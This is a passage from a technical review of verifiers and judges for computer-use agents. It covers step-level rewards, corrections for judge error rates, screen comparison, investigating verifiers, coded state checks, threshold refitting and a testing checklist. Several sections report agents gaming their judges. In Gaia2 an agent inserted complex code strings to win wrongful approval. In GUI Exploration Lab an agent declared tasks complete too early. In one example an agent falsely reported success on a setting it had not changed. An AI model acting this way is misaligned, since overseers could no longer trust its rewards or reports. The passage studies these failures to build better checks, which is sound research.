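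A step verifier can be useful as a reward. Chen and colleagues used GUI-Shepherd to score each step while training a phone agent on AndroidWorld, and *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports that this raised task success by 7.7 points. GUI-Shepherd was itself trained partly on AndroidWorld, so the agent may have stayed close to actions and screens the verifier had learned. The result also doesn't show whether the gain would have become a loss with longer training.

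Wang and colleagues did follow their judges through training, using the prompted 4B judge's verdicts to train one agent and the trained judge's to train another. The trained judge agreed with the checking program 81.4% of the time and the prompted judge 77.8%. The trained judge's lead was 4.2 points in the first half of training and 3.2 in the second, so it mostly lasted as the agents changed. However, each judge assessed a different agent. The paper also reports how many successes the judges missed but not how many failures they approved, which is the error that would increase if an agent learned to exploit its judge. On 74 held-out tasks involving several applications, the agents solved 13 before training, 15 after training with the prompted judge and 17 after training with the trained one, a difference of only two tasks between the judges.

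Two other papers describe clear exploitation. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent that works through tool calls learned to insert strings of increasingly complex code, which led the language model judging its actions to approve them wrongly. Adding a style check stopped this. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), an agent navigating simulated screens learned to declare its task complete too early, and its reward rose quickly as its runs became shorter. The paper attributes this to sparse feedback and the choice of actions, and doesn't say that a learned verifier supplied the reward. Restricting the agent mostly to clicks solved the problem, but that wouldn't be possible for an agent that has to decide when to stop.

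### Corrections that go out of date

A team can measure a verifier's error rates and adjust the rewards for them. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, did this with a prompted Qwen2-VL-7B judge that assessed the final screenshot of each run. They estimated its error rates on separate tasks for macOS, Windows and Linux, then replaced each verdict (1 for success, 0 for failure) with

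corrected reward = (verdict − f) / (t − f)

where t and f are the judge's true and false positive rates. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, an approved run earns 1.17 and a rejected run earns −0.5. Over many runs, successes average 1 and failures average 0, as they would with a perfect judge. Agents trained on corrected rewards completed 5.1 percentage points more tasks on average than agents trained on the raw verdicts, and 12.6 points more than agents without this training.

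The correction is accurate only if the judge's error rates stay fixed as the policy changes. If the agent learns to produce failures that the judge approves 60% of the time, the average corrected reward for a failure rises from 0 to (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.5. The formula also gives every approved run on the same operating system the same reward, whether the run succeeded or failed. The team would need to label new runs during training to keep the correction accurate.

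## What makes step selection more reliable, and at what cost?

Different failures need different remedies. New labels, for example, can keep a verifier's error rates up to date but can't supply evidence that the verifier never receives. Drawing the action on the screenshot, self-grounded verification and finer score scales take few extra resources because they change only the prompt or how the score is read. The other remedies take more, and several of them work best after the agent has acted.

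| Failure | Remedy | Can it help choose among candidates before the agent acts? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier mispredicts what an action will do | Compare the screens before and after the action | Only with predicted screens | Undoing the mistakes it finds |
| The screenshots lack the evidence | Let the verifier operate the application | Only by inspecting the current state | Many extra model calls |
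| The verifier misreads small details | Read the application's data with code | Only if someone has specified the right state | Code for each application and task |
| The threshold doesn't suit the new setting | Re-estimate the error rates | Yes, if the agent uses a threshold | Labels from that setting |
| The verifier replaces right actions and uses too many calls | Compare candidates only on doubtful steps | Yes | A score for every first proposal |

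### Comparing the screens before and after

To check an action's result, Qian's VisCritic passes the screenshots from before and after the action through the same image encoder. It subtracts one set of features from the other, patch by patch, and gives the most weight to the patches that changed most. It then combines this difference with the action and the instruction to estimate whether the action succeeded, how far it advanced the task and what kind of error occurred, such as "no effect" or "wrong target".

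The training set has about 202,000 examples and needed no new human labels. Steps from successful runs served as right actions. To create wrong ones, Qian paired a screen change with a different action, swapped in a screen from another run, or used two nearly identical screens. Other wrong examples were steps from failed runs, taken after the run seemed to diverge from a successful one. The labels are rough because successful runs also contain useless steps.

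VisCritic predicted whether an action had succeeded with an F1 of 85.2% on AndroidWorld, compared with about 70% for two critics that reason in text. In a more controlled test, Qian kept the prediction layers the same and varied only how the critic received the screen change. F1 was 66.2% with text descriptions, 70.5% with raw pixel differences and 84.6% with VisCritic's learned features. Text did worst on purely visual changes, such as a toggled icon.

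Qian also measured task success, using the same retry procedure after every low score. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 website tasks, VisCritic raised a Qwen2.5-VL agent's success from 22.8% to 29.4%, and GUI-Critic-R1 raised it to 26.5%. On OSWorld's desktop tasks, GUI-Critic-R1 did slightly better than VisCritic, at 17.4% against 17.1%. VisCritic had no training data from either benchmark. On AndroidWorld, it raised another agent's success from 19.8% to 24.8%, but there were only 34 test tasks, so the gain amounts to fewer than two tasks. The check takes 66 milliseconds per step, while an application typically takes one to three seconds to respond.

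VisCritic is at a disadvantage before the agent acts, because it has to work from predicted screens, which are simplified layouts. If the predictor doesn't account for "Search" discarding an unsaved date, the predicted screen will still show the date, and VisCritic may approve the tap. Qian lists small text changes, such as a counter going from 3 to 4, as a weakness even with real screenshots. A change from "12 May" to "12 June" in a check-in field is about as small.

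A separate check after each action may be unnecessary. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) argues that a check before the next action finds the same errors one step later, using a screenshot the agent needs anyway. The delay does little harm after a wrong tap in a calendar, but a check that follows "Pay now" comes too late, so the system asks for separate confirmation of irreversible actions.

### Letting the verifier investigate

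Sometimes the recorded screens don't show whether an action worked. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to turn on Ubuntu's "Do Not Disturb" mode. The agent clicked the switch, the menu closed, and the agent reported success. The paper's verifier, VAGEN, reopened the menu and found the switch still off.

VAGEN is an outcome verifier that works in three stages and stops as soon as it has enough evidence. It first reads a summary of the agent's actions and the final screenshot. If these are inconclusive, it looks up earlier screenshots. If it still needs more evidence, it runs commands or operates the interface itself.

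With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both agent and verifier, VAGEN's verdict matched the human-checked one on 92.9% of OSWorld runs. The same model was 84.7% accurate when it judged from the action history and the last 15 screenshots. VAGEN took an average of 17.4 steps to check each run, while the agent had taken 28.5 to attempt the task. Without the tools for operating the environment, VAGEN needed 6.4 steps, but its agreement with the benchmark's test programs fell from 83.1% to 78.5%.

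OS-Themis, by Li and colleagues, uses fewer resources to gather evidence and never touches the live application. One model picks milestones from a recorded run, and a second compares the screens before and after each one. A third looks for missing milestones and weak evidence, and a fourth gives the verdict. Across eight underlying models and 1,409 runs, its accuracy averaged 81.6%, compared with 73.9% and 62.8% for two simpler judging methods.

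With Qwen3-VL-235B, checking every step instead of selected milestones lowered OS-Themis's accuracy from 88.0% to 83.3%. Li and colleagues think that many correct but unimportant steps hid the decisive failures. Requiring every milestone to pass was much worse, because agents often finish a task despite a failed step. The system then recognised only 5% of successful runs.

Neither OS-Themis nor VAGEN was built to choose the next action. OS-Themis with a smaller model missed most of the wrong steps on CUAStepBench, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that VAGEN provides no step-level signal. A step verifier could use the same tools to inspect the current state, for example by scrolling up to read the check-in date before the agent taps "Book". But it can't tap "Book" on a real hotel account just to see what happens, because the action may be impossible to undo. In a virtual machine, it could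 try each candidate action and then restore the earlier state, though Cui and colleagues found that restoring snapshots is slow and replaying actions is error-prone. Even inspection can change the state, as when opening a message marks it as read, so Cui and colleagues recommend a sandbox with limited permissions and read-only access where possible.

### Reading the application's state

Checks written in code can avoid the visual errors altogether. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses programs to inspect 33 desktop applications through browser debugging tools, office software interfaces, databases and saved files. People judged 120 finished runs. The coded checks matched their verdicts on 113, and a model judge that could look up screenshots matched on 95. For individual requirements within the tasks, the coded checks matched human judgments 97.3% of the time and the model judge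 92.2%.

Many of the judge's mistakes involved agent errors that are barely visible on screen. For example, an agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells. The sheet looks almost right, but a program that reads the cells finds the error immediately.

The programs needed a lot of work, although coding agents did most of it. On average, each application has 17.7 inspection functions and each task has 6.9 checks. In 450 trial runs, Wei and colleagues traced 76 disagreements with a model evaluator to faults in the checks, and an automatic repair process fixed 68 of them. The checks' agreement with people on the 120 runs rose from 85.2% before the repairs to 94.1% after. Before the repairs, the checks were only about six points better than the model judge. The comparison also favours code because Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks that code couldn't fully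 check, such as those that depend on whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects two boxes.

Coded checks can also be too strict. In one OSWorld task, the agent must name a photo after the mountain it shows. Cui and colleagues found that the test program rejected "Mount Huashan.jpg" because it accepted only variants such as "Mount Hua.jpg". Their annotators agreed that the benchmark had wrongly failed 34 of Claude's 361 runs.

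Such checks rarely exist for intermediate steps. The OpenComputer programs read the final state, which is the same whichever route the agent took. A check on each step would need a list of acceptable states along every reasonable route. Many right actions, such as opening a calendar, also leave the stored data unchanged, so a database query can't distinguish them from useless ones. A program that reads the current state also doesn't predict what the next tap will do.

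Some intermediate checks are practical. On the booking page, a short program could read the check-in field and block "Search" until it contains 12 June. A person or a model would have to write that rule. The judge in VeriCUA, by Wang and colleagues, writes its own checks, each of which makes a series of permitted reads and tests the result. *StructAgent* (2026) runs read-only checks at the boundaries between parts of a task, where the expected state is easier to specify than after every tap.

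### Refitting the threshold to a new setting

When the verifier still ranks actions well but its scores have shifted, a labelled sample can be enough to correct for the shift. Suppose a developer moves the hotel agent to a ferry site and labels 100 proposed actions, 50 right and 50 wrong. The last column of the table below uses the earlier formula for picking at random among accepted actions, with four candidates and a policy whose samples are right 60% of the time.

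| Threshold | Right actions accepted | Wrong actions accepted | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 45 of 50 (90%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 77% |
| 0.65 | 42 of 50 (84%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 84% |
| 0.80 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 78% |

The old threshold of 0.50 accepts too many wrong actions, and 0.80 often rejects all four candidates. The best of the three is 0.65, but the estimates are imprecise. With 50 wrong actions in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 20% false positive rate is 11–33%. Predicted success is 88% at the lower limit and 78% at the upper. With only 50 labelled actions, 25 of each kind, the interval would be 9–39%. For the 84% true positive rate, the interval is 71–92% with 100 labels and would be 65–94% with 50.

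A sample of this size can reveal a badly misplaced threshold, but it can't reliably show whether 0.65 or 0.70 is the better threshold. The developer should also measure the final error rates on actions that weren't used to choose the threshold, because the one that looks best on a small sample probably does so partly by luck.

A balanced sample of right and wrong actions is hard to get from a good policy. If 90% of its actions are right, a random sample of 100 will include only about ten wrong ones. A verifier that accepts two of those ten could have a false positive rate anywhere from 6% to 51%.

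Balancing the sample causes a different problem, because precision depends on the mix of right and wrong actions. At the 0.65 threshold, 42 of the 52 accepted actions in the sample are right, so precision is 81%. If only 20% of the policy's proposals on the live site are right, precision there is 51%, even with the same true and false positive rates.

The difference in mix also distorts estimates of the policy's quality. In the sample, 17% of the rejected actions are right too. Applying the sample's 81% and 17% to the live verdicts suggests that the policy is right 38% of the time, almost double the true figure. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, avoid this bias with the same correction that Sumyk and Kosovan applied to rewards:

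share of right actions = (share accepted − f) / (t − f)

The verifier would accept 32.8% of the live actions, so the estimate is (0.328 − 0.20) / (0.84 − 0.20) = 20%, which is the correct value. The estimate is still uncertain because it relies on only 100 labels. Even with unlimited live verdicts, the interval proposed by Lee and colleagues would run from about 2% to 32%.

As with rewards, the correction fails if the error rates change. If the verifier accepts 40% of the wrong actions on the live site, rather than the 20% assumed, the formula gives 45% when the true value is 20%. The labels therefore have to come from the same policy and site as the actions being measured.

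### Calling the verifier only where it is likely to help

An agent can use a verifier less often by checking only actions that change stored data, such as submitting a form or sending a message. *Screenshots Are Not State* (2026) estimates that a typical office task has 15 to 60 actions, of which only one to three are such "commits". If a check wrongly stops 2% of right actions, running it on all 40 steps of a task will interrupt 55% of otherwise perfect runs, compared with 4% if it runs only on two commits.

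Checking only commits doesn't prevent wasted steps, and the check has to catch any earlier error that still matters. On the hotel site, it would have to detect the wrong date just before payment. The developer also has to know which actions are commits and how much harm each could do if it's wrong. *Task-State Governance* (2026) separates actions that a later action can offset, such as a message that can be followed by a cancellation, from irreversible ones, such as completing a payment. Irreversible actions justify a stricter threshold and perhaps a person's approval.

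*SWE-VERIFIER* uses a score instead of the type of action to decide which steps need more attention. It covers only a text-based coding agent, but it has the most detailed cost comparison. A small model based on Qwen3.5-4B scores the agent's first proposal, and the agent executes it unless the score falls below a threshold. In that case, the policy proposes alternatives and the same model picks one.

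Most of the saving comes from sampling fewer actions. If a fraction c of steps gets n candidates and the rest get one, the policy generates 1 + c(n − 1) times as many actions as it would with one candidate per step. With three candidates, that is 3 times as many if every step gets alternatives, but 1.07 times as many if 3.43% of steps do.

The researchers tested the method on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified and averaged the results over three runs. Costs are relative to those of the same agent without a verifier.

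| Method | MiniMax-M2.7: solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 75.5% | 1.00× | 72.6% | 1.00× |
| Best of three complete runs | 75.9% | 3.50× | 74.3% | 4.19× |
| Every step, policy as its own judge | 75.3% | 3.35× | 72.7% | 3.99× |
| Every step, untrained small model | 76.4% | 2.26× | 72.5% | 2.03× |
| Low-scoring steps, untrained small model | 76.9% | 1.20× | 73.6% | 1.17× |
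| Low-scoring steps, trained small model | 77.2% | 1.09× | 74.3% | 1.13× |

The trained model compared candidates on fewer than 4% of steps. It costs much less, but its gain in success rate is less certain. For MiniMax-M2.7, the gain is about nine of 500 tasks, and the margin of error on the agent's own result is ±1.4 points. The researchers also chose the threshold for that agent using 202 of the same 500 tasks. The DeepSeek result is a fairer test, because they fixed the threshold in advance and had never trained the verifier on that model's actions.

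The cost figures exclude the small model, although it scores the first action at every step. They also exclude the training data, for which the team executed 30,000 actions to observe their results and GPT-5.6 then labelled them. Replaying actions this way is easy in a copied code folder but much harder in a live web account.

Comparing candidates more often sometimes made the agent worse. On the 202-task subset, the agent with one trained version of the verifier solved 72.3% of tasks when candidates were compared on 0.47% of steps, but 67.2% when they were compared on every step. The agent alone solved 68.5%. The researchers suggest this happened because the verifier's training candidates were too varied. They came from weak and strong models, with near-duplicates removed, whereas candidates from a single policy may differ only slightly. The verifier could therefore recognise a poor first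 proposal without being good at ranking the alternatives.

Spacing the checks evenly didn't help either. In single runs with MiniMax-M2.7 as its own judge, the agent solved 75.0% of tasks when candidates were compared every five steps and 76.6% when they were compared only in the final phase of the work. Success fell to about 70% when the policy's prompt included instructions to make its proposals diverse and a notice that a verifier would choose among them. The researchers think this disrupted the policy's usual way of working.

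Screen agents could adopt part of this design without losing accuracy. Bel's override rule always keeps the greedy action if it scores at or above a threshold, so an agent could score that action first and sample alternatives only if the score is below the threshold. The agent would make the same choices with fewer calls.

Few comparable figures exist for screen agents' delay and number of verifier calls. *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, lists 0.7 seconds per decision and 4.3 seconds per step for V-Droid, but notes that GUI-Shepherd's results don't give separate figures for verifier calls or delay.

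### Testing a verifier before use

A developer can find most of the problems described so far with one set of labelled candidates and a few repeated tests.

1. **Hold out whole applications.** Choose applications that played no part in training the verifier, writing its prompt or tuning its threshold. Fix all the settings before collecting results. For a trained verifier, also test an untrained copy of the same model, since a drop on new applications may only mean that they are harder.

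2. **Label every candidate.** Run the intended policy and save the screens it reaches, including those that follow a mistake. At each screen, keep the greedy action and several samples, and have people label each distinct action. Allow more than one right answer.

3. **Measure ranking within steps.** Use only steps with at least one right and one wrong candidate. Record how often the top-scoring action is right and how many right–wrong pairs are in the right order, and count a tie as half. Compare both figures with random choice on the same steps.

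4. **Compare with greedy decoding and majority vote.** Use the same candidates for all three, and count the steps that the verifier repairs and breaks relative to the greedy action. If it repairs 30 of 500 steps and breaks 15, the gain is 3 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 5.6 if the steps are independent. Steps from the same task usually aren't, so calculate the interval by resampling whole tasks.

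5. **Change the policy.** Repeat the test with an agent whose actions the verifier has never scored, preferably a stronger one. If the verifier accepts more wrong actions, refit the threshold only if it still ranks candidates as well as before.

6. **Reword the prompts.** Write several versions of the verifier's question and of the user's instruction without changing their meaning, and count how many choices change. Run the original wording twice as well, to measure how much the choices vary by chance.

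7. **Run complete tasks in a sandbox.** Give majority voting the same number of model calls as the verifier. Record task success, delay, irreversible mistakes, and how often the agent stops too early or carries on after finishing.
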